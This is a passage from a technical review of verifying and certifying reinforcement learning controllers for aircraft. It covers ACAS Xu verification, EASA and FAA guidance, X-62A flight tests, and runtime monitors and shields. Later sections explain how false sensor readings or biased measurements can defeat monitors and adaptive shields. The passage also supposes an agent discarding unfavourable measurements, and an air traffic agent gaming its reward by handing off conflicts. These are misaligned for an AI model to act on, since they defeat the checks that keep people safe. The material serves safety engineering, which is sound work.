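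### Exact on the grid, and only as good as the table

A Safety Net is guaranteed to agree with the original table only at the states the table lists, and a real aircraft's state is nearly always between them. HCAS lists directions 9° apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5°. That is an error of about 3,100 feet for an intruder 40,000 feet away, or six times the near-collision distance, and about 390 feet for one 5,000 feet away. The guarantee does not show that the advisory for the rounded position is also right for the real one.

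An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, offered a stronger guarantee, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and at one fixed pair of speeds. Its developers divided the space of these encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to check every point in each box, even those between the states listed in the table. Whenever they could not prove that the network agreed with the table, they stored that box's advisory.

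A Safety Net also reproduces any errors in its table. If the table specifies a turn into an intruder's path, the Safety Net will too. Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check meets several objectives in the assurance process of EASA, the European aviation regulator. This is plausible for objectives about matching a specification, but showing that the specification keeps aircraft apart requires a closed-loop analysis. Bak and Tran's backward search should suit a Safety Net well, because both rely on rounding the inputs to a finite set.

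### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test, but their size no longer makes them a hard one. Developers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). That competition allowed six hours for 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, an average of 116 seconds each, whereas Reluplex had taken 50 hours on property 6 alone.

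The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The questions about a network of that size usually concern small changes to one image, so answering them does not show that tools can answer broader questions such as property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time. Property 7 covers every distance, direction, heading and speed in the system's operating range.

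The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. It splits the problem into cases where those bounds are too loose, then tightens the bounds in each case. The runner-up, Vibecheck, takes a similar approach. Stanley Bak, co-author of the ACAS Xu study, built it with a colleague in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

A verification tool can have bugs, so the competition gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. One entrant, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and optimisation. When it finds none, it may report that the property holds, although its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. An engineer relying on a tool's answer therefore needs to know whether it is backed by a proof.

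Some tools can also write out their reasoning as a proof that a separate program can check. A version of Marabou, the successor to *Reluplex*, does this, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to make its proofs smaller. The experiments include the ACAS Xu networks and three other problem sets from the competition, the only ones that this version could handle in reasonable time.

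Rounding errors also remain a problem. Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but a computer rounds every number. If an output lies very close to the limit, two programs running the same network can give different verdicts on whether it violates the property. In 2026 the organisers set a single software version for checking counterexamples, which makes the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues point out that this does not settle which verdict is right in borderline cases. An aircraft maker would need to verify the network as its own computer runs it.

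Other researchers calculate how likely a violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method for finding upper and lower bounds on this probability and tests it on ACAS Xu networks. These bounds are closer to the failure rate that a safety case needs, if the assumed mix of encounters is realistic.

The networks used in closed-loop verification are still much smaller than the image classifiers. The controllers tested in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units, and the largest have about as many units as a single ACAS Xu network. One test is to show that a system's four state variables all stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. The starting values lie in a box 0.1 wide in each dimension, which is less than a millionth of the permitted region's volume.

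## Civil aviation guidance for reinforcement learning

A verified network can fly on a civil aircraft only if an aviation authority accepts the evidence. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both rely on a 2011 software standard, DO-178C, which assumes that people write programs line by line. EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning in June 2026, but that guidance is not binding.

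### Tracing requirements to code

Under DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, if a program must sound a warning when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up, an engineer can point to the lines that compare the altitude with 500. Developers also trace code back to requirements, so an inspector who finds a line that serves no requirement has found either an error or a missing requirement.

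A policy's behaviour comes from training, and its weights do not correspond to individual requirements. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can say which of them make the aircraft turn away from an intruder on the left. Engineers can trace the code that runs the network, but that code only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and it would be identical for a policy that turned towards the intruder.

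Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires tests that take every branch of the program and show that each condition in a decision can change the result. In a simple implementation of a network, the only decision that depends on the sensor readings is whether a unit's sum is positive. One input usually makes some sums positive and others negative, so a single test can cover nearly the whole program, however bad the weights are.

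*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* argues that existing aviation rules offer no adequate way to show compliance for reinforcement learning, and proposes new requirements. Engineers supply the right answers in supervised learning, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the actions a reinforcement learning agent finds are often unpredictable. *A Safety Net for ACAS X* avoids much of this problem because a table gives the correct advisory for every listed state, but most developers who choose reinforcement learning have no such table.

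### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers choose a *development assurance level* based on the worst effect a failure could have. For large airliners, certification guidance also limits how often each kind of failure may occur. The last column below applies the rule of three to that limit, at 95% confidence.

| Worst effect | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Failures allowed per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
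|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | A | 71 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | C | 62 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | D | 26 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 | No limit | None |

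A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. Aircraft makers calculate a system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of its parts, and have never tried to demonstrate it through that much flying. They must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. For functions whose failure would be catastrophic, authorities accept software that meets the Level A objectives of DO-178C, which gives no failure rate for software. If those objectives do not fit a learned policy, its developer has no established failure rate to offer instead.

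Simulated hours accumulate much faster. GIGAFLOW, the driving simulator described earlier, covers 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on one computer. At an average of 20 km/h, that is 80 million hours, so 38 such computers could simulate 3 billion hours in the same time. A detailed flight simulator would run far more slowly, but accuracy is the harder problem. If a simulator leaves out a hazard that destroys an aircraft once in a million hours, a policy could pass the full test and still be a thousand times more dangerous than allowed.

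### The W-shaped process

EASA has been developing its guidance on machine learning in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance, but can refer to it when agreeing with a manufacturer how to certify a particular product.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They go down one side from requirements to design to code, then up the other side, testing the code against the design and the finished system against the requirements. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with a Swiss developer of learned systems for aircraft, adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, the developer has to:

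1. Set requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect and check the data.
3. Choose the type of network and the training method.
4. Train the network and verify the result.
5. Convert the trained network into a version for the aircraft's computer.
6. Verify that version and integrate it with the rest of the system.
7. Check the data and learning independently, and confirm that the component meets its requirements.

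The sixth step matters because conversion can change a decision. Aircraft computers may store numbers less precisely than the machines used for training. In the lane-keeping example, the Q-values at a reading of 25 cm were −3.9 for steering left and −3.7 for going straight. Rounding to whole numbers makes both −4, so neither action ranks above the other.

Reinforcement learning fits the second step badly. There is usually no fixed set of data to check, because the policy generates its own by acting in a simulator. The situations it meets change as the policy changes. An aircraft that learns early in training to keep away from storms will collect little experience of flying near them. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the simulator, the reward and the choice of training situations, and then test the finished policy in the states it reaches.

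### Generalisation, stability and robustness

According to Christensen and colleagues, Issue 2 requires numerical bounds on how well a model generalises, checks that it meets its requirements, and evidence that it is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, including in rare conditions. They add that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input.

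*Generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not part of training. If a model is tested on n independent cases, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most its observed error rate plus √(ln 20/(2n)), the same margin as in CROP's certificates. For a model with errors in 1% of 10,000 tests, this bound is about 2.2%.

A bound based on the training data is much weaker, because training selects the network that happens to do well on those data. The simplest correction allows for every network that training could have produced. With 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. The natural logarithm of that number, about 288,000, is added to ln 20 under the square root. A margin of 0.01 would then require about 1.4 billion independent training examples. More refined methods give tighter bounds but need assumptions about the network or its training.

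Developers using reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by running the frozen policy on new simulated episodes, which are easy to generate. They need to count whole episodes instead of single decisions because each decision affects the next observation. The resulting bound may be excellent, but it holds only for the mix of situations that the simulator produces.

EASA uses *stability* in two senses. A learning method is stable if small changes in the training data produce a similar model, and a trained model is stable if small changes in its input produce similar output. For reinforcement learning, the first sense should also cover changes in the random choices made during training, since two runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce quite different policies.

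The second meaning is close to a robustness certificate, but the requirement to cover the whole operational design domain is difficult to meet. Katz and colleagues checked the robustness of ACAS Xu networks at five points. If engineers divided the range of each of five inputs into ten parts, they would have 100,000 regions to verify. With 25 inputs, the number used in the highway experiments described earlier, they would have 10²⁵. Verification programs can often handle large regions at once, but they would have to save an enormous amount of work to make this practical.

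EASA uses *robustness* to refer to performance in adverse conditions, such as unusual weather or a degraded sensor. These conditions can involve changes larger than the small perturbations that most certificates cover. The agency lets developers choose their methods, and it has funded MLEAP, a research project on measuring generalisation, the completeness of data, and robustness. Christensen and other researchers at the German Aerospace Center propose a method for defining the operational design domain, because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do it.

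### What the June 2026 draft adds

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment from 3 June to 12 August. The document extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where people may supervise from a distance or be absent.

The draft's most useful change for reinforcement learning may be its attention to training scenarios. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains that developers should show that their data, scenarios or stored knowledge are correct, complete and representative. The first V of the W-shaped process now covers scenarios as well as data. This suits a policy that learns in a simulator. However, a complete set of scenarios is even harder to define than a complete set of photographs, because the policy's own actions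 change how each scenario develops.

EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. Since engineers cannot trace an output to a line of code, they instead show that the system produced it within the conditions the developer declared. EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability, but it is a weak one, because the backward search described in the previous section found collisions well within the range where ACAS Xu was supposed to work.

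The draft divides Level 3 in two. At Level 3A, the system acts on its own and a remote human steps in when alerted. At Level 3B, no human takes part, and EASA proposes *delegated oversight*, in which an independent system does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. This resembles runtime assurance, where a separately checked monitor can override the policy.

Splitting the safety requirement between a policy and a separate oversight system can make testing practical. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous decision once in 10,000 hours, and the oversight system misses one such decision in 100,000. If they fail independently, a dangerous decision gets through once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, the developer could support the first figure with 30,000 hours free of dangerous decisions, and the second with a test in which the oversight system catches all of 300,000 dangerous decisions.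 But if both systems rely on the same faulty sensor, they can fail together, and multiplying the two figures greatly underestimates the risk.

EASA also proposes to give credit for a *net safety benefit*. If a system clearly makes flying safer overall, its developer could work to an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Under DO-178C, moving from Level C to Level D cuts the objectives from 62 to 26. There is a reasonable case for this, because strict requirements can delay equipment that would save lives. However, the developer would have to demonstrate the benefit, and a good average can hide encounters in which the system itself creates the danger, as happened with the early ACAS Xu networks.

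### Binding rules and the joint standard

EASA's formal rulemaking lags behind its concept papers. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act, which leaves most aircraft regulation to aviation law. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The omission follows from the rulemaking plan, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which bases the work on Issue 2.

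Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September EASA had not published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Developers of reinforcement learning systems therefore cannot yet rely on a finished set of European rules.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. That objection would apply to most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Formal verification partly addresses it, since a proof can rule out a dangerous action even if nobody understands why the network chooses other actions. But it would not help a pilot who needs to know why the system has just recommended a descent.

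EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing an industry standard for learned software, ED-324/ARP6983, to accompany the rules. In June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a workshop on software safety, gave the end of the year as the planned publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the group next meets on 7 December.

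This group has also left reinforcement learning for later. It plans a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Requirements to fill those gaps would still have to be written, so an agreed standard will probably take longer.

The same page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is misleading for a frozen policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, because the same input on the same computer will normally produce the same action. Randomness mainly affects training, and the uncertainty in use comes from not knowing how the policy will respond to untested inputs.

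### Learning from one product at a time

The FAA starts with individual products and expects to draw general policy from them. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the agency and the applicant use an *issue paper* to settle how the applicant will show that it is safe. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The agency plans to deal with the fixed systems first because they are simpler.

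This approach makes both sides deal with a real design. A team certifying a taxiing aid, for example, has to decide which runway markings the aid must recognise and what happens when it misses one. However, issue papers often contain commercial secrets, so the next applicant may learn little from them. EASA publishes its expectations early and publicly, but risks writing objectives that nobody can meet.

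EASA and the FAA differ in emphasis. EASA tested parts of Issue 2 on practical cases, including a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. Both authorities could also recognise the joint standard once it is finished, as they did with DO-178C. An American applicant with a reinforcement learning controller could start discussions with the FAA now, but would have few precedents to follow.

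### Evidence for an air traffic control agent

Air traffic control is a plausible early use because a human controller can check the agent's advice. Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, develops AI agents to direct air traffic. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes how such an agent works in an operational trial.

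The agent observes traffic through live radar data and flight plan updates. Its action is to recommend a *clearance*, an instruction to a pilot such as a turn or a climb. A human controller decides whether to issue it. The policy stays frozen throughout the trial.

The training reward has to turn a controller's priorities into a number. With made-up values, it might subtract 1,000 points whenever two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, one point for each clearance, and a tenth of a point for each extra mile flown. An agent with this reward could learn to pass two converging aircraft to the neighbouring controller just before they get too close, since it loses no points for what happens outside its own area. Checking the policy against its requirements, as EASA asks, would expose this fault, which would not show up in the total reward.

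Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, so the UK's Civil Aviation Authority would decide whether such an agent could enter service. EASA's framework is still a useful guide to the evidence the agent would need. Because a controller makes each decision, the agent belongs to Level 1, which NPA 2025-07 covers, but the proposal would exclude it because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

The developers would first declare the area, the types of aircraft and the amount of traffic the agent can handle. If they trained it with at most 15 aircraft at a time, it would need to warn the controller when a sixteenth was approaching. The training scenarios should include storms, emergencies and pilots who misunderstand an instruction.

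Developers could support a claim about generalisation by running the frozen policy through new simulated traffic. If 10,000 independent one-hour sessions passed without two aircraft coming too close, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 such events per 10,000 hours. The sessions would have to differ in their traffic conditions as well as their random numbers, because simulations of a quiet day would provide little evidence about how the policy performs on a busy one.

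Stability should require that every clearance the agent might recommend within the radar's error range keeps the aircraft apart. This is a better requirement than "similar input, similar output", because turning an aircraft left or right may be equally safe, so a small radar error that switches between them need not matter. The recommendation should also stay the same long enough for a controller to use it, because a recommendation that changes at every radar update is useless even if each version is safe.

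Robustness tests should include missing data as well as noise. Suppose radar reports arrive every six seconds and two aircraft are flying towards each other at 450 knots each. If one report is missed, each aircraft will be 0.75 nautical miles past its last reported position, so the two will be 1.5 nautical miles closer than the agent's data show. Developers could also train an attacker, as Shi and colleagues did with the walking robot ANYmal, to choose radar errors, winds and pilot delays within realistic limits.

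During the trial, a second network estimates the future reward from the current traffic, and the controller can see this estimate as a sign of the agent's confidence. This sign is doubtful because a low estimate may mean only that the traffic is difficult, and a high estimate can be wrong, as KataGo's was just before it lost its ring of stones. The developers would need to show that the estimate falls before the agent makes mistakes.

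The trial can test only part of the closed loop. When the controller rejects a recommendation, the traffic follows the controller's plan, so the trial doesn't show where the agent's plan would have led. EASA's draft allows developers to collect experience in "shadow operations", in which a system runs without controlling anything. Such a test shows whether a reinforcement learning agent's individual recommendations look sensible. Finding out what happens after twenty recommendations in a row requires simulation or a trial in which controllers follow the advice.

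Developers also need evidence that the controllers are reliable. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and controllers miss a tenth of these, so that one in 10,000 reaches a pilot. If months of good advice make the controllers less careful and they miss half, the rate rises to one in 2,000, even though the policy has not changed. Developers would therefore have to measure how often controllers catch planted errors, and measure it again after the controllers have worked with the agent for some time.

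## Reinforcement learning agents flying the X-62A test jet

Learned agents first flew a full-size fighter jet in December 2022, with a pilot on board who could take over at any moment. Engineers can automate this kind of takeover with *runtime assurance*, in which a separately checked monitor overrides the learned policy before the aircraft leaves safe limits. Under stated assumptions, they can then prove that the aircraft stays safe even if they have proved nothing about the policy.

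### From simulated dogfights to a crewed opponent

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. In August 2020 it held a contest between agents flying simulated F-16s. The winning agent, which Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, was one of four developers whose agents later flew the X-62A.

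DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights of the X-62A by reinforcement learning agents. The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The agents flew it over several days against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. The programme manager reported some differences from the simulator's results but no major problems. DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft first, and saved a year or more by skipping that step.

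Agents had to meet performance targets in simulation before they could fly. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the targets as a kill in more than 90% of matches where the agent attacked and a loss in fewer than 10% of those where it defended. These targets mostly concern how well an agent fights, though the company also measured how smoothly the agent handled the controls.

According to DefenseScoop (2024), the X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and flew against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000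 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the agent, but never had to during the dogfights.

The flights are weak evidence of how often a safety pilot would need to intervene, although Kohler presents them as proof that machine learning can fly safely. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the system stayed the same, but the team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average.

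A safety pilot may also have very little time. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision when 2,000 feet apart. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, put more weight on the aircraft's built-in limits. He told Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that because of these limits, software can perform poorly while the aircraft and crew are "never really at risk".

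The tests have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the lack of real-world sensors and of uncooperative opponents among the X-62A's limitations. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to steer the jet towards another aircraft, as Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The jet will get a radar next. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, which lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

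### Taking over before it is too late

Suppose a jet is flying at 600 feet per second straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace. Its backup manoeuvre is a level turn with the wings banked at 60°. The radius of that turn is

V²/(g × tan 60°) = 600²/(32.2 × 1.73) ≈ 6,460 feet

A jet 6,000 feet from the edge has broken no rule, but this turn can no longer keep it inside. A monitor that waited for a violation would act too late, so it has to check whether the aircraft can still recover. It repeats these steps many times a second:

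1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict where that action would lead by the next check.
3. It predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over at that point.
4. If the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over now.

To guarantee safety, engineers need a set S of recoverable states. Every state in S must be within the limits, and from every state in S at least one action must keep the system in S:

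for every s in S, there is an action a such that f(s, a) is in S

Here f(s, a) is the state at the next check, and the system must also stay within its limits between checks. Control engineers call a set like S *control invariant*. The monitor accepts the policy's action only if f(s, a) is in S, and otherwise uses a backup action that keeps the system in S. A system that starts in S therefore stays there for as long as it runs.

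Calculating the largest possible S is impractical for a system with many state variables. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state. They calculate the manoeuvre's smallest margin to any limit and check that it ends in a state from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in such a state, the current state belongs to S.

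### Stopping a train in time

A train makes the calculation easier because it moves in only one dimension. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, consider a train at position x, moving at speed v, that must stop before point e. Braking at a rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, so it is in a recoverable state if

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

Every T seconds, the policy chooses between braking and accelerating at a rate A. The monitor allows acceleration only if the train could still stop afterwards:

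x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and can change its action once a second. It needs 200 m to stop. If it accelerates for one second, it travels 20.25 m and reaches 20.5 m/s, and then needs another 210.1 m to stop. The monitor therefore allows acceleration only if at least 230.4 m remain.

With 225 m left, the train can still stop comfortably, but the monitor rejects a proposal to accelerate and applies the brakes. If the train accelerated, it would have 204.75 m left a second later and would overrun by about 5 m even with full braking.

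The safety proof is short. While the train brakes, its position plus its remaining stopping distance stays constant, so braking never violates the first inequality. The train accelerates only if the inequality will still hold at the end of the interval. This inequality also implies that the train has not passed e. None of these steps depends on how the policy makes its choices, so the policy can be a network of any size, or even a random number generator.

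### Shields that adapt

A *shield* filters a policy's actions in the same way. Researchers often use one during training too, so that the policy can explore without crashing. The shield depends on an estimate of how strong the brakes are, and a cautious estimate can make the train very slow.

Feng and colleagues let the shield learn such quantities while the train runs. An engineer writes the proof with symbols in place of numbers, for example "for any upper bound on the slope's effect, this rule is safe". A proof assistant checks it once, and the shield then inserts better bounds as measurements arrive. Because the difficult reasoning happens in advance, the shield added at most 15% to training time in their experiments.

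Suppose the track slopes downhill by a constant but unknown amount, which could reduce the train's braking by up to 0.5 m/s². Without measurements, the shield has to assume braking of only 0.5 m/s² and a stopping distance of 400 m. The train then measures the slope's effect 100 times and gets an average of 0.1 m/s². If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shield accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error, the upper bound is

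0.1 + 4.75 × 0.1/√100 ≈ 0.148 m/s²

The guaranteed braking is now 0.852 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 235 m. A single measurement of 0.1 would have given a bound of 0.575, which is worse than the original 0.5, so the shield would not have used it.

Each new estimate uses up part of a fixed *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designer will accept. Once the budget runs out, the shield keeps its existing bounds. The learned agent can help decide when to combine measurements, but it must not see their values first. Otherwise, it could discard the unfavourable ones and make the track look flatter than it is.

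The table shows the results for four simulated tasks. The numbers of crashes are averages over repeated runs.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a fixed shield | Reward with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
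| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No shielded agent crashed during or after training. In the aircraft task, a variant of ACAS X, the unshielded policy still crashed 25 times in 10,000 steps after training. The adaptive shield learns whether the other aircraft is also trying to avoid a collision and, if so, can allow gentler manoeuvres. These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, and the researchers could ensure they held because they built the simulations.

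### Guardrails on the real jet

Singletary and colleagues tested runtime assurance on the X-62A itself in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends commands gradually instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180° turn. A human pilot flew the jet in these tests and tried to break the limits, standing in for a badly behaved policy.

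Over five flights and 14 tests, Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and inside its permitted airspace in the others. The system never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues still count every test as a success. The overshoot did no harm, but it shows that a guarantee that holds for the model can fail for the aircraft. The model assumed the controls respond with a simple lag, but the real ones are more complicated.

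A trained attacker might have found larger errors than the pilot did. The proof for Guardrails covers every possible sequence of commands, so a better attacker could gain only by exploiting differences between the model and the real jet. A trained attacker is worth trying because it could reveal those differences.

Published evidence for runtime assurance over a learned policy on this jet has so far come mainly from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that steers a simulated X-62A away from another aircraft when a controller trained by reinforcement learning would have flown towards it. The real jet's tests in April 2026 included software to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the operator. The software came from 3Laws Robotics, which Singletary co-founded, according to InternetUA's *Американський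 винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). The Air Force's account does not include how often the software intervened.

### Approving the monitor instead of the network

Runtime assurance can greatly reduce the work of approving a learned controller. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes it as a way to avoid the prohibitive cost of formally verifying an autopilot. In the train example, an inspector would check one inequality and the brakes, however many weights the policy has. The developer can also retrain the policy without redoing the proof, which is valuable for a project like ACE that changed its software often.

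The monitor must remain simple for this to work. Lazarus and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the rule that decides when to switch. This may reduce unnecessary interventions, but a learned rule needs its own verification, so part of the original problem returns. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) also train a switching rule, but combine learning with a method that can guarantee safety. They do this because existing monitors tend to intervene too early and can in principle still allow safety violations.

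The monitor also protects only against the dangers its designers specified. It can keep a jet above 18,700 feet while the policy wastes fuel or misses its target. If an attacker alters only the policy's inputs, the jet may stay safe but spend the whole flight on its backup manoeuvre, unable to carry out its task.

Approval would still have to cover the model of the dynamics. If wet rails reduce the train's braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s², it needs 250 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 200. A monitor whose model still assumes 1 m/s² would treat 210 m as enough, and the train would overrun by 40 m. Guardrails' model leaves out wind. In the earlier example, the jet takes about 17 seconds to turn parallel to the edge of its airspace, and a 50-knot wind could push it about 1,400 feet further in that time. Engineers can add a margin for wind, but it must cover the strongest wind in which the aircraft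 will fly.

A safe fallback must also exist. The X-62A had thousands of feet of clear air to turn in, whereas some walking robots have no safe way to stop. Even a level turn can be dangerous if another aircraft is in the way or the jet is losing speed. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues report that speed dropped rapidly in some tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* concludes that developing suitable backup controllers still needs significant research.

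### False readings can defeat the monitor

A monitor that receives correct readings can block a dangerous action even if an attacker has completely fooled the policy. But the policy and the monitor often rely on the same sensors. Suppose the train has 225 m left, and an attacker makes its position sensor report 235 m. Accelerating safely requires at least 230.4 m, so the monitor allows it. One second later the train can no longer stop in time, even if the next reading is correct and the brakes work perfectly.

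A false speed reading can do more damage. If the train is moving at 20 m/s but the sensor reports 18 m/s, the monitor calculates that 189.4 m is enough room to accelerate, but the train needs 200 m just to stop. With 190 m left, the monitor would still allow acceleration although no safe action remained.

If engineers know the largest possible error, they can allow for it. In the position example, subtracting 10 m from every reported distance would have prevented the overrun. This applies the idea of a perturbation set to the monitor instead of the policy. The calculation is much easier because the monitor uses a short formula. However, an attacker can still cause an error larger than the assumed limit.

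Adaptive shields give an attacker another target. If an attacker lowers every measurement of the slope's effect on the downhill track by 0.1 m/s², the measurements average zero and the shield's upper bound on the effect falls to 0.048 m/s². The shield then calculates a stopping distance of 210 m when the train needs 222 m. Averaging more measurements removes random noise but not this error. A fixed shield, which always assumes 400 m, would keep the train safe. The safety theorem of Feng and colleagues does not cover this attack because it requires measurement errors to follow the declared noise distribution.

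If an agent and its monitor both use the same live infrared sensor to locate another aircraft, one false detection can mislead both. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the lack of ground truth during operation as a general limit on runtime monitoring. Separate sensors help if they work on different principles, because an attacker who blinds an infrared camera may not be able to deceive a radar. The X-62A's safety pilots could also look out of the window, so they did not have to rely only on the agent's data. An uncrewed aircraft would need another independent source of information.

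## Power grids and medical dosing under the EU AI Act

A power grid has to keep running and a patient in shock needs immediate treatment, whereas a jet can turn back from the edge of its airspace. Researchers have trained some reinforcement learning agents to keep power lines from overloading and others to recommend drug doses in intensive care. Both uses can fall under the EU's AI Act. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model fail, but sets no numerical threshold for how well a system must resist them.

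### What Article 15 requires

Article 15, in the version the European Commission publishes online, applies to the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It has four main requirements:

- The system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep to it throughout its life.
- The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and which measure of accuracy the provider used.
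- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans can contribute to this.
- The system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial inputs, which can include detecting and responding to them as well as preventing them.

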